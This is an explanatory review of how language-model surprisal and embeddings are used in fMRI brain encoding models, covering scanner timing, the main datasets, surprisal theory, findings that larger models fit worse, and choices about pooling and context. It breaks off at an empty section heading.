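# Language-model surprisal and embeddings in brain encoding models, and what the comparisons can show

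## What a brain encoding model is and what it is fitted to

A brain encoding model is a regression that predicts measured brain activity from features of a stimulus. In language research, the stimulus is usually speech or text, and the features describe the rate, sounds and meanings of its words. Neuroscientists fit these models to learn what information different parts of the brain carry while a person follows a story. Many of the features now come from language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model can provide both a surprisal value and an embedding for each word. Surprisal is a single number that measures how unexpected the word is, given the words before it. An embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network computes while predicting the next word.

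Language-model surprisal and embeddings both predict activity in the brain's language areas, sometimes very well. It is less clear what this shows about brains or language models, and the disagreement is often about how slowly a scanner works and how fast people talk.

### What the scanner records

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in the blood. According to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a review by Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), active tissue uses more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local vessels overcompensate, with blood flow rising by 30–50% and oxygen consumption by only 10–15%. The extra fresh blood washes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, which disturbs the magnetic field and darkens the image, so the image brightens at that spot. Researchers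 call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

The effect is small, typically 0.6–0.8% of the baseline. It peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline. The timing varies between people and brain regions, so an analysis that assumes one standard curve can be off by a second or two. The BOLD signal follows the electrical activity from incoming signals and local processing more closely than it follows the spikes that neurons send over long distances.

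A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that each give a separate signal, and records them all in one image, the scan volume. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) supplies much of the data in this field. Its scans used voxels 2.6 mm across, which gives more than 80,000 per brain, and took one volume every two seconds. The interval between volumes is called the repetition time (TR), and a storyteller says about six words in those two seconds.

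Each scan volume therefore mixes responses to many more than six words. If the response to each word takes 12 to 20 seconds to fade and the speaker says three words a second, each volume contains traces of the last 36 to 60 words. The response to a single word, such as "reached", can't be picked out by looking at a scan. A regression has to estimate the contribution of each kind of word from hours of speech in which the words occur in different combinations. Because the response is slow, anything that changes over several seconds, such as the speaker's pace, survives the blurring much better than a difference between two neighbouring words.

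### What a language model supplies

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns every token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from other tokens. In the models most relevant here, that information comes only from earlier tokens. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. It is old by the standards of current AI, but it ranked first in an influential early comparison with brain data, and brain researchers have kept using it. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) chose it for most of the analyses in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* for that reason.

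After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales* gives an example from the story its participants heard. After the words "The wild wine was called", the model assigns a probability to each word in a large vocabulary. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in this case the probability of "ink grapes", the word that came next.

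For an embedding, researchers take the vector itself, usually from a middle layer. These embeddings are contextual because the layers mix in the preceding words, so the vector for "bank" after "river" differs from the one after "savings". Older methods produce static embeddings, which give each word the same vector wherever it appears.

One pass of one model can therefore provide both kinds of feature. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) takes surprisal and internal vectors from the same small Google model, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers. If surprisal predicts a brain area's activity, that activity is related to a definite quantity, but if the vectors predict it better, the gain could come from anything the 2,304 numbers jointly describe. Surprisal and the vectors are also not independent, because the model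 uses its vectors to compute the probabilities from which surprisal is derived.

### Features plus a linear readout

Lepori and colleagues define an encoding model by two components: a feature extractor, which turns the stimulus into a vector, and a linear readout, which maps the vector onto the brain response. For a single voxel $v$ the prediction at scan volume $t$ is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_j w_{vj}\, x_j(t),$$

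where $x_j(t)$ is the value of feature $j$ once the analyst has matched it to the scanner's pace and to the delay of the blood response. The features are the same for every voxel. Fitting changes only the weights $w_{vj}$, and each voxel in each person gets its own set.

The readout is deliberately simple, just a weighted sum of the features. A weighted sum cannot work out the topic of a sentence or the referent of a pronoun, so the model can predict a voxel that tracks such things only if the features already express them in a form that a weighted sum can use. This is why Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in their tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, treat each set of features as a hypothesis about what some part of the brain represents. They test the hypothesis by predicting responses to material that was not used in the fitting. If the prediction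 succeeds, they write, one may conclude that some of the information in the features is also present in the brain activity.

A contextual embedding reflects the identity of the word, its grammar, the topic of the passage and, to some extent, the word's position in the text. A successful fit does not show which of these produced it. LeBel and colleagues add that a voxel probably represents several kinds of information at once, so a successful fit with one set of features does not rule out another set.

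*Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity* distinguishes encoding models, which predict brain activity from stimulus features, from decoding models, which do the reverse. A decoder might try to recover the gist of a story from scans of the listener. That can be useful, but *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that a decoding model cannot describe how the brain processes anything, because it predicts causes from their effects. An encoding model does go from stimulus to response, but the same paper warns that its fitted weights are hard to interpret and that any interpretation depends on how far the model generalises. A language model also starts from a transcript, while a listener starts from sound, and the regression doesn't require the model's intermediate steps to match the brain's.

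### Word meaning across the cortex

*Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (Huth, de Heer and colleagues, 2016) made this approach familiar in language research, though it did not use a present-day language model. Huth and colleagues scanned seven people as they listened to more than two hours of *The Moth Radio Hour*, an American programme of true stories people tell about their own lives. Earlier experiments had compared a handful of conditions, such as tools and animals, but Huth and colleagues wanted to cover whatever came up in the stories.

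They described each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 common English words, such as "above", "worry" and "mother", in a large body of text. Words with related meanings get similar profiles: those of "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, while those of "month" and "tall" correlate at −0.22. The regression also included word rate (the number of words per scan volume) and the sounds of speech, so that their effects would not be attributed to meaning, and the researchers discarded the weights for these after fitting. They then tested the fitted models on a new ten-minute story, and the models predicted responses in large parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex in both hemispheres.

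The model had 985 weights for each of tens of thousands of voxels, so Huth and colleagues summarized them, finding about four dimensions of meaning that the listeners shared. The strongest dimension had people and social life at one end and places, numbers and physical description at the other. They used these dimensions to build an atlas with 77 meaning-selective areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right.

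Two details of the study matter for later work. Its embeddings were static, so "month" had the same 985 numbers in every sentence. The atlas also leaves out Broca's area, the classic frontal language region, because word meaning did not predict its activity significantly better than simple features like word rate and speech sounds.

### The language network

Huth and colleagues searched the whole cortex, but many later studies cover only the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, mainly on the left, that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonwords. The network's position differs between people, so researchers find it with a short separate test called a localizer.

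Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the standard reading version in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*. Participants see twelve items one at a time, for 450 milliseconds each. The items form either a sentence, such as "The speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting", or a string of pronounceable nonsense, such as "las tuping cusarists fick prell". Both conditions involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. Within five broad zones of the left hemisphere, derived from scans of 220 other people, the researchers select the 10% of voxels whose response to sentences most exceeds their response to nonsense. The network therefore has roughly the same layout in everyone, but its exact location differs from person to person. The paper introduces a faster version, with 200 milliseconds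 per item, that locates the network in a single run of three and a half minutes.

Localizing the language areas in each person is worthwhile because areas with quite different functions lie next to them, and averaging across people blurs these areas together. According to *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, the localizer identifies the same regions whether people read or listen, so a reading-based localizer can be used in a listening experiment.

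Not every dataset includes a language localizer. LeBel and colleagues ran localizers for visual, motor and auditory regions, but did not compare responses to sentences and nonwords. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) used those recordings to demonstrate *LITcoder*, a software library for building encoding models, and located the language network with an atlas instead. There is some evidence that using an atlas makes activity in the language network less predictable. In *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension*, Hari, Binhuraib and colleagues (2026) predicted activity in the same recordings from word rate, surprisal and embeddings together. Activity in language networks derived for each individual was more predictable than average activity in a fixed atlas region. For the auditory and visual networks, the two methods gave equally predictable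 activity.

### The recurring datasets

A few sets of recordings carry a large share of the argument.

| Dataset | Participants | Stimulus | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeBel | 8 listeners | 27 spoken stories from *The Moth* | About 6 hours per person; over 10 hours more for three of them |
| Natural Stories fMRI | 78 listeners | Recordings of the Natural Stories texts | Ten texts, 10,256 words in all |
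| Pereira2018 | 10 readers | Short passages, shown sentence by sentence | 384 sentences (9 people) and 243 sentences (6 people) |
| Blank2014 | 5 listeners | 8 of the Natural Stories texts | 1,317 scan volumes, about 44 minutes |
| 7T sentences | 8 listeners | 200 varied sentences | Each sentence heard three times |

The datasets differ in what counts as one observation. In the story datasets, it is one scan volume, in which responses to nearby words overlap. In Pereira2018, each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by four seconds of rest, and the researchers estimated one response per voxel for the whole sentence. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* adds that participants read everything three times and that the analysis averages the three readings. The recordings that Lepori and colleagues use, from a 7-tesla scanner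 rather than the usual 3-tesla one, also give one value per voxel per sentence. Estimating one value per sentence gives cleaner but far fewer measurements. A regression that predicts responses to 243 sentences from GPT2-XL's 1,600 features has more weights than observations.

The datasets also trade off the number of participants against the hours of data from each. Because a separate model is fitted to each voxel of each person, LeBel and colleagues collected a lot of data from a few listeners, and found that predictions improved as they added stories to the fit. Dupré la Tour and colleagues defend such small groups by arguing that each participant is a complete replication, with separate data for fitting and testing. Natural Stories fMRI has more participants and less data from each. Its texts last about an hour at a storyteller's pace, and *A Deep Learning Approach to Analyzing Continuous-Time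 Cognitive Processes* models average activity in six left-hemisphere language regions of each listener.

*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* explains that the editors of the Natural Stories texts added many rare words and constructions to make them slightly harder to read, while trying to keep them natural. Blank2014 uses the same texts, so agreement between it and the larger dataset is weak evidence that a result would hold for other stories. Hadidi and colleagues also analyse recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of five people who read 52 sentences word by word. These recordings don't depend on slow changes in blood flow, but they cover very little text.

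### What researchers want from the fits

Researchers use these fits to answer three questions. The first is what a given brain area responds to, which the atlas of Huth and colleagues addresses. The second is whether the brain predicts upcoming words. *Neural tracking of surprisal in Spanish-English bilingual children* gives the usual reasoning, which is that listeners form expectations, so a word that conflicts with them should draw a larger response. Surprisal measures how unexpected the word was. The third and most ambitious question is whether language models represent language as brains do. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that this work merely relates one black box to another.

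All three often rest on the same statistic, encoding accuracy, which is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on data not used for fitting. But they need different evidence. A map of what an area responds to can be correct even if the features resemble nothing inside the brain, as long as they track the right property of the words, whereas a claim about shared representation requires that resemblance. In their review *Linguistics and human brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) accept good predictions as a sign that language models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing, but ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone infers a common mechanism.

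## Surprisal as a regressor

Surprisal represents each word of a story as a single number, so an encoding model gives it one weight per voxel. A positive weight means that activity rises when a word is less expected. Embeddings have thousands of weights, which are harder to interpret. But a word's surprisal depends on several choices researchers make in computing it, and even a clearly positive weight has more than one possible explanation.

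### From token probabilities to bits

As a formula, the surprisal of a word $w$ is

$$s(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context}).$$

Surprisal calculated with a base-2 logarithm is measured in bits. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A word with probability 1/1000 has about 10 bits. Some researchers use the natural logarithm instead, which multiplies every value by the same constant and does not change how well a regression fits.

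Language models assign probabilities to tokens, and a less common word often consists of several. The probability of the whole word is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so the surprisals add up. Suppose a model splits "swarming" into "swarm", with a probability of 0.25, and "ing", with a probability of 0.5 after "swarm". The word then has a probability of 0.125 and a surprisal of 2 + 1 = 3 bits. *When Context Misleads* (2026), which examines how language models process incoherent passages, instead uses only the first token's surprisal for multi-token words. In the example that gives 2 bits, which is the surprisal of the next word starting with "swarm".

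Spaces cause a subtler error. Tokenizers for English usually attach a space to the front of the token that follows it, so the token " car" marks where a word starts but not where it ends. The next token could be "pet". Suppose the model gives " car" a probability of 0.10, and after it gives 0.8 to tokens that start with a space and 0.2 to "pet". Multiplying the token probabilities gives "car" 0.10 and "carpet" 0.02, a total of 0.12, although the model gave only 0.10 to all words starting with " car". Across the whole vocabulary, the word probabilities then add up to more than one.

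In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) move the probability of each space from the word after it to the word before it. This correction lowers the probability of "car" from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 and raises its surprisal from 3.3 to 3.6 bits. It matters most for short words that also begin many longer ones.

Surprisal also depends on how much earlier text the model receives. GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens, and the Natural Stories texts are about that long or slightly longer. When a text is too long, Lin and Schuler start a new window that repeats the second half of the old one, so every new word in it has at least half a window of context. The first words of a story have almost no context, which partly explains their high surprisal. *Neural tracking of surprisal in Spanish-English bilingual children* therefore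 uses the first part of its story only as context and leaves the matching brain recordings out of the analysis. *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales* deliberately computes surprisal from contexts of different lengths. More context does not always bring surprisal closer to human behaviour. Lin and Schuler cite Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022), who found that surprisal from models with unrestricted context underpredicts reading times in English and Japanese.

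All of these calculations start from a transcript, which already identifies each word and where it begins and ends. *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) instead uses models trained on audio, whose units last 20 or 40 milliseconds. A speech model assigns a probability to one particular recording of a word, while surprisal theory concerns the word itself, however someone pronounces it. The paper uses sampling to estimate the word's probability, which is a sum over all the ways of saying it. It then tests the resulting surprisal values against listeners' pupil size, a common measure of mental effort, for 162 recorded sentences.

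### Surprisal theory

The rationale for using surprisal as a regressor comes from research on reading. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two papers. Hale (2001) proposed that reading times depend on the probabilities that a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, assigns to the possible structures of an unfinished sentence. Levy (2008) developed this into an account of how people allocate effort among those possibilities. This work led to the claim that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal.

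The logarithm isn't arbitrary. Oh, Clark and Schuler (2022), in *Comparison of Structural Parsers and Neural Language Models as Surprisal Estimators*, explain that surprisal can measure the effort of revising one's hypotheses about a sentence. Suppose a listener entertains many hypotheses $T$ about how the sentence will go, each of which settles what the next word will be. When the word $w$ arrives, it eliminates every hypothesis that implied a different word. The survivors had a total probability of $P(w)$, and they now have to add up to one, so each becomes more probable by a factor of $1/P(w)$. The standard measure of the distance between the new beliefs and the old ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then

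$$\sum_T P(T \mid w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(T \mid w)}{P(T)} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(w)} = s(w),$$

where every probability also depends on the earlier words. If a word eliminates three quarters of the probability, the surviving hypotheses become four times as likely, and the revision costs 2 bits.

The hypotheses could be grammatical structures, meanings or anything else, and the processing difficulty would still depend only on the word's probability. Supporters consider this an advantage, because they can test the theory without deciding what listeners represent. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think it has encouraged researchers to treat probabilities from different language models as interchangeable, even though the models compute them in different ways.

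To test this, they compared three models of similar size, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, with people's completions of 3,085 sentences. For example, people completed "The baby's face puckered when she ate something" with "sour", "salty", "bitter" and "slimy". The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, but no model's correlation with the human answers exceeded 0.45. The probability of people's completions grew gradually from layer to layer in Pythia, but changed sharply at the end in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

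The differences between layers hardly matter for a regression, because it uses only the final surprisal values, which are nearly the same for GPT-2 and Pythia. The differences do matter for explaining a good fit by how the model computes its predictions. The models' modest agreement with people is a problem for both purposes. Agreement was weakest for improbable words, which have high surprisal, although Buxó-Lugo and colleagues note that this may partly reflect how few people gave each unusual answer.

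Most tests of strict proportionality use reading times, and *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* supports it. Sentences that lead readers into a wrong analysis, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", are an exception. Surprisal from neural language models correctly predicts that readers will slow down at "fell", but it greatly underestimates the delay (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021; Arehalli and colleagues, 2022; both cited by Lin and Schuler).

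### Failed prediction or difficult fit

A surprisal effect doesn't require the listener to have predicted anything, although surprisal theory is often taken as a theory of prediction. At the end of the sentence about the baby, the listener may have had "sour" partly in mind before hearing it, which left little work to do when it came. Or the listener may have waited for the word and then found it easy to connect with a puckered face. In both cases, "wooden", which has a much higher surprisal, would take more effort.

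Researchers have disagreed for decades about what drives the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger for words that don't suit their context. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes the two main accounts, in which the N400 reflects either the difficulty of integrating the word into what came before or how much of the word's meaning still has to be activated when it arrives. Even on the second account, the earlier activation need not come from prediction, because related words in the context could have produced it. *Text difficulty modulates the surprisal effect in self-paced reading* refers to "predictive/integrative" processes, which leaves open the choice between prediction and integration.

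The choice is even harder with fMRI because the blood response is too slow to separate activity just before a word from activity just after it. A positive weight for surprisal in a brain region is evidence that the region responds more strongly to words that are improbable in context, but not by itself evidence that the region had predicted a different word.

### Surprisal in the language network

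Early fMRI studies of surprisal in natural speech and text gave conflicting results about whether it had effects and where. *fMRI reveals language-specific predictive coding during naturalistic sentence comprehension* (Shain, Blank and colleagues, 2020) lists four of these studies, with 22 to 40 participants each. None of the four tested its models on held-out data. One, by Brennan and colleagues (2016), used several simple measures of surprisal based on two- and three-word sequences, and most of its comparisons in the language network were null or negative. Others found effects in areas not considered specialized for language, such as the brain stem and the amygdala.

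Shain and colleagues collected a larger dataset, the Natural Stories fMRI recordings, from 78 people who listened for 13.5 minutes on average. They wanted to know whether surprisal affects activity in the language network or in the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active during almost any difficult task, including arithmetic and holding things in memory. There were reasons to expect effects in both, since the multiple-demand network might supply extra resources when a sentence becomes hard to follow, or track the broader context and send predictions to the language areas.

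The language localizer can find both the language and multiple-demand networks in each listener, because multiple-demand areas respond more to the nonwords, which take more effort to read. It identified six language regions and twenty multiple-demand regions per person.

The study calculated surprisal with a 5-gram model and a parser, neither of which is a neural language model. The 5-gram model used statistics on sequences of up to five words in a large news corpus, so its surprisal values depended on the previous four words, and it contained no explicit grammar. The parser was trained on grammatically annotated articles from *The Wall Street Journal*. It added up the probabilities of the possible structures of the sentence so far, but didn't directly record which words tend to occur together. Putting both measures into the same regression could show whether the brain responds to word sequences,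 grammatical structure or both.

The regression also included the loudness of the recording, the time since the start of the scan, word rate and word frequency. Shain and colleagues estimated the shape of the blood response from the data instead of assuming the standard curve. They divided each recording into 60-second stretches, used alternate stretches for fitting and testing, and checked whether removing a surprisal measure worsened predictions for the test stretches.

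In the language network, each measure improved the predictions even when the other was already in the model, and their effects were similar in size (0.21 for the 5-gram measure and 0.24 for the parser, in standardized units). Removing the 5 most responsive listeners did not change this. In the multiple-demand network, neither measure improved the predictions, and a direct test confirmed that the effects were larger in the language network.

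Shain and colleagues conclude that language-specific areas make the predictions, using grammatical structure as well as familiar word sequences. The evidence for the effect's location is good, but it is less certain that the effect comes from prediction. They acknowledge that it could partly reflect easier integration.

Shain and colleagues report in their abstract that the model captured "over 37% of explainable variance on held-out data". To estimate how much variance was explainable, they predicted each listener's responses from the average responses of everyone else who heard the same story. Those predictions accounted for 6.18% of the measured variance in the language network. The encoding model accounted for 2.30%, which is 37.2% of the variance that listeners had in common.

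The 37% is for the whole model, which includes word rate, loudness, frequency and time in the scan as well as surprisal. The tests that removed one measure at a time show that surprisal contributed something, but the percentage doesn't show how much.

In the multiple-demand network, other listeners' responses explained only 1.34% of the variance, so the story produced little shared activity for any feature to predict. That fits the view that the network isn't much involved in following a story, but it also means a small surprisal effect there would have been harder to detect.

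### Larger models, poorer fits

Surprisal from a modern language model may not fit brain activity much better than surprisal from a 5-gram model, even though the modern model predicts text much better. In earlier reading studies, surprisal predicted reading times more accurately as language models improved. But when Oh and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 that differed in size but had the same training data, the larger the model, the worse its surprisal predicted how long people spent on each word. Surprisal from a parser they built, which used explicit grammar and much less training text, often did better than surprisal from the neural models.

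Their fMRI results showed no trend, but they had tested only a few models. Lin and Schuler revisited the question with 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, which range from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used surprisal from each model to predict activity in the language network, first in the Natural Stories recordings and then in Pereira2018. Pereira2018 has only one response per sentence, so for that dataset they used the surprisal of the sentence's last word.

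In both datasets, the fit on held-out data got significantly worse as the models grew. The result for Natural Stories is more secure, because the trend remained significant there, but not for Pereira2018, when Lin and Schuler averaged the responses across participants and fitted simpler regressions. The last word's surprisal is also a rough measure of a whole sentence's, since a sentence can contain many surprising words and still end predictably. In both datasets the trend was less regular than for reading times, which Lin and Schuler attribute to the greater noise in brain recordings.

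Will Turner reported a similar result in an April 2026 talk, *A spatiotemporal hierarchy of surprisal sensitivity in the human brain*. He found that word surprisal from larger language models was worse at predicting neural responses to speech, which he called "somewhat counterintuitive".

Rare words are the usual explanation for why surprisal from larger models fits reading times less well. A large model trained on an enormous amount of text gives unusual nouns and adjectives higher probabilities, and therefore lower surprisal, than a person would, but readers still slow down at them. Oh and colleagues (2024), cited by Lin and Schuler, found that word frequency accounts for the link between model size and poorer fit. Lin and Schuler only speculate that this explanation also applies to fMRI, and they did not analyse rare words separately.

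The regression for Natural Stories included each word's position in the sentence and its length in letters, but not its frequency or the word rate. If surprisal from small models follows word frequency more closely than surprisal from large models does, as the rare-word explanation implies, some of the small models' advantage could come from the brain's response to frequency itself. Repeating the comparison with frequency in the regression would help test this.

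Lin and Schuler tested only models from 2022 or earlier, and they expect newer and larger ones to do substantially worse. If they are right, an old, small model may be a better source of surprisal values for a brain study than the model that predicts text best, because its errors are closer to human ones. By contrast, embeddings from larger models have often fitted brain data better, although *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) reports the reverse once the analysis controls for their greater number of dimensions.

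### What surprisal may stand in for

Surprisal correlates with many other properties of words. If a regression omits one of these properties, the estimated effect of surprisal can include that property's effect. Total surprisal over a scan volume also rises with the number of words spoken during it, because surprisal is never negative.

Word frequency is one of the closest alternatives to surprisal as an explanation. Rare words are usually harder to predict, and in the Natural Stories recordings frequency, expressed on the same logarithmic scale, correlated with surprisal at 0.78. Shain and colleagues included frequency in their model and still found surprisal effects, so the difficulty of retrieving rare words can't easily account for them. But with surprisal in the model, rarer words were associated with a lower BOLD signal. Shain and colleagues did not expect this and suggest several possible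 causes, including blood flow diverted to more active areas. Strongly correlated features can also produce such reversals in any regression, because each weight describes only what a feature adds to the others.

Entropy measures how uncertain the next word is before it arrives. If the possible next words are $v$, it is

$$H = -\sum_v P(v \mid \text{context})\,\log_2 P(v \mid \text{context}),$$

which is the average surprisal to expect at that point. The two quantities can come apart. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and whichever word comes has a surprisal of 2 bits. If one word has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, but one of the unlikely words would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits. A brain area that responds to uncertainty would be active before the word, and one that responds to surprise after it. The blood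 response blurs the two together, so a regression has to rely on places in the story where they differ.

*Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children* (2026) put surprisal and entropy into one model, together with a measure of how much each new piece of text changed the language model's internal representation of the story. In some regions of the right hemisphere, outside the classic language areas, the BOLD signal rose with entropy and fell with surprisal. Surprisal theory would suggest more activity for surprising words. The result doesn't refute the theory, because the theory doesn't make claims about every part of the brain and the weights of two related measures are hard to interpret separately. But it shows that a region can respond to predictability in a way the theory doesn't describe, so studies need to report the sign of the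 weight as well as the improvement in fit.

Semantic distance is a different kind of competing regressor. Researchers represent words or passages as vectors and measure how far apart they are, often by the angle between them. Unlike surprisal, this measure mostly ignores grammar and word order. In "he kicked the bucket", "bucket" is easy to predict from the idiom but distant in meaning from "kicked". A word can also be close in meaning to everything before it and still be very unlikely because it is the wrong part of speech.

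The distance also depends on what the word is compared with. *Measuring brain sensitivity to semantic distance in spoken narrative comprehension* distinguishes between linking a word to the previous word and fitting it into the gist of the story. A word can be close to the previous word but far from the gist, or the reverse, so a study that finds no effect of one distance could still find an effect of the other.

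*Neural tracking of surprisal and semantic distance in naturalistic movie viewing* (O'Leary, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures using fMRI scans of 20 adults who watched the whole of *500 Days of Summer*. O'Leary and colleagues started with encoding models based on basic features of the sound and the picture. Adding either surprisal or semantic distance improved predictions in the upper temporal lobe on both sides, the left inferior frontal gyrus (which includes Broca's area) and the right cerebellum. In the temporal cortex of both hemispheres, each measure also explained some variance that the other did not. They interpret this as evidence that the brain tracks both the probability of a word and how its meaning relates to what came before. At a minimum, semantic distance as they measured it does not fully account for the surprisal effect in the temporal cortex.

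## Language-model embeddings as regressors

Semantic distance reduces a pair of vectors to one number. An encoding model can instead use the vectors themselves as regressors, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which property of a word matters. The model's scores still depend on how researchers turn a transcript into vectors that match the scans.

### From transcript to scan volume

Researchers first choose how much earlier text the language model receives with each word. The simplest method is a sliding window. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, give the model each word together with the 20 words before it, so the vector for the hundredth word depends on words 80 to 100. Every word after the first 20 gets the same amount of context, but the model processes nearly every word 21 times, and the amount of computation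 grows with the length of the window.

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, needed a method that took less computation for very large models. They let the context grow from the start of the story until it reached 512 tokens, cut it back to the latest 256 and let it grow again. After the opening, each token had between 256 and 512 tokens of context, or roughly one to two and a half minutes of speech.

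When the context grows over the course of a story, the vectors partly reflect how much text came before, so early in the story they indicate how recently the scan began. In some voxels the signal also drifts during the first minute of a scan, possibly for reasons unrelated to the story, such as the scanner's magnetization settling. Antonello and colleagues found that the regression can use the vectors to predict this drift, which inflated measured accuracy by up to 20%, mostly in early auditory cortex. They excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story from scoring.

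Researchers usually keep the vectors from one layer and then combine tokens into words. A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, but there is no equivalent rule for vectors. If the tokenizer splits "swarming" into "swarm" and "ing", some researchers keep only the vector at "ing", which the network computed with "swarm" as context. Others average the two vectors, as Lin, Zhu and Schuler do in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. The average includes the vector at "swarm", which the network computed before the word was complete.

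The last step, called pooling, merges all the vectors that fall within one scan volume. If the volume covers $n$ tokens with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the three simplest options are

$$\text{last-token: } h_n, \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \text{sum: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

Last-token pooling keeps only the last token's vector, which contains some information about the earlier words if it is contextual but none if it is static. Mean pooling gives all the words equal weight but loses their order and number.

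Sum pooling also loses the order of the words, but it keeps their number. Suppose one entry of the vector is about 2 for every word. The sum is then about 6 for a volume with three words and about 12 for a volume with six, while the mean is about 2 for both. With sums, a voxel that responds only to faster speech would seem to respond to whatever that entry represents.

Binhuraib and colleagues compared these options on three sets of story recordings, using vectors from the smallest GPT-2. Last-token pooling gave the lowest accuracy in all three. Mean and sum pooling gave similar accuracy, and a smoothing filter that weights words by their timing did as well or slightly better. Part of the sum's accuracy may come from word rate, so the similar scores don't show that the mean and the sum carry the same information.

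For datasets with one response per sentence, last-token pooling is easier to justify, because the final vector can contain information from the whole sentence. However, training only encourages a network to keep information that helps predict later text, and networks may differ in how much other information they keep. The pooling method can therefore favor one model over another and change their ranking.

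Binhuraib and colleagues also tabulated the choices made in four earlier studies, and no two used the same combination of pooling, context and method of allowing for the delay in the blood response. These differences alone make accuracies from different papers hard to compare.

### What context adds

A static embedding such as GloVe uses one vector for all the senses of "bank". In *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, Jain and Huth (2018) tested how much an encoding model improves when each word's vector also depends on the preceding words. GPT-2 did not exist yet, so they used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text one word at a time and carries a state forward from each word to the next.

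Jain and Huth (2018) trained an LSTM on more than 20 million words of Reddit comments. Its input was the 985-dimensional static embedding from the 2016 atlas, and each of its three layers had an output of the same size, so the static and contextual encoding models had the same number of weights. They extracted 60 versions of the contextual vectors, one for each combination of layer and context length from 0 to 19 words. They fitted encoding models with each version to fMRI recordings of six people listening to eleven *Moth* stories, one of which was used for testing.

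Nearly every contextual version predicted brain responses to the test story better than the static embedding. Accuracy rose with context length and levelled off after 10 to 15 words, about where more context stopped improving the network's next-word predictions. The middle layer did best. Short contexts tended to work best for auditory areas, and long contexts for higher-level language areas.

Part of the improvement came from the network learning a better vector for each word in isolation, since the first layer beat the static embedding even with no preceding words. To test whether context also contributed, Jain and Huth replaced the preceding words with random ones, and accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell when they swapped contexts between different occurrences of the same word, so that "dog" in "this is my dog" might receive the context from "I saw the dog". The actual preceding words therefore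 improved accuracy, though they might have done so by identifying the topic as much as by changing the meaning of the current word.

Off-the-shelf static embeddings and language models usually differ in training text, vocabulary and vector size, so a comparison between them mixes several differences. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) removed some of these differences by training GloVe, LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT models on the same text with the same vocabulary. BERT, unlike GPT-2, uses the words after a given word as well as those before it. The brain data came from 51 people who listened to all of *The Little Prince*.

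Even the untrained models predicted activity above chance. Untrained GloVe, which assigns each word a fixed random vector, reached an average correlation of about 0.063 in the most responsive voxels. These vectors let the regression learn that the same word tends to produce a similar response each time, even though they contain no meaning. Untrained GPT-2 and BERT did worse because their vectors for a repeated word change with context in random ways. After training, GPT-2 and BERT outperformed both GloVe and the LSTM, so context helps an encoding model only if the network has learned to use it.

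In recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of people listening to a podcast, contextual vectors still clearly outperformed GloVe when both were reduced to 50 dimensions, so their advantage isn't just due to their length.

### Choosing a layer

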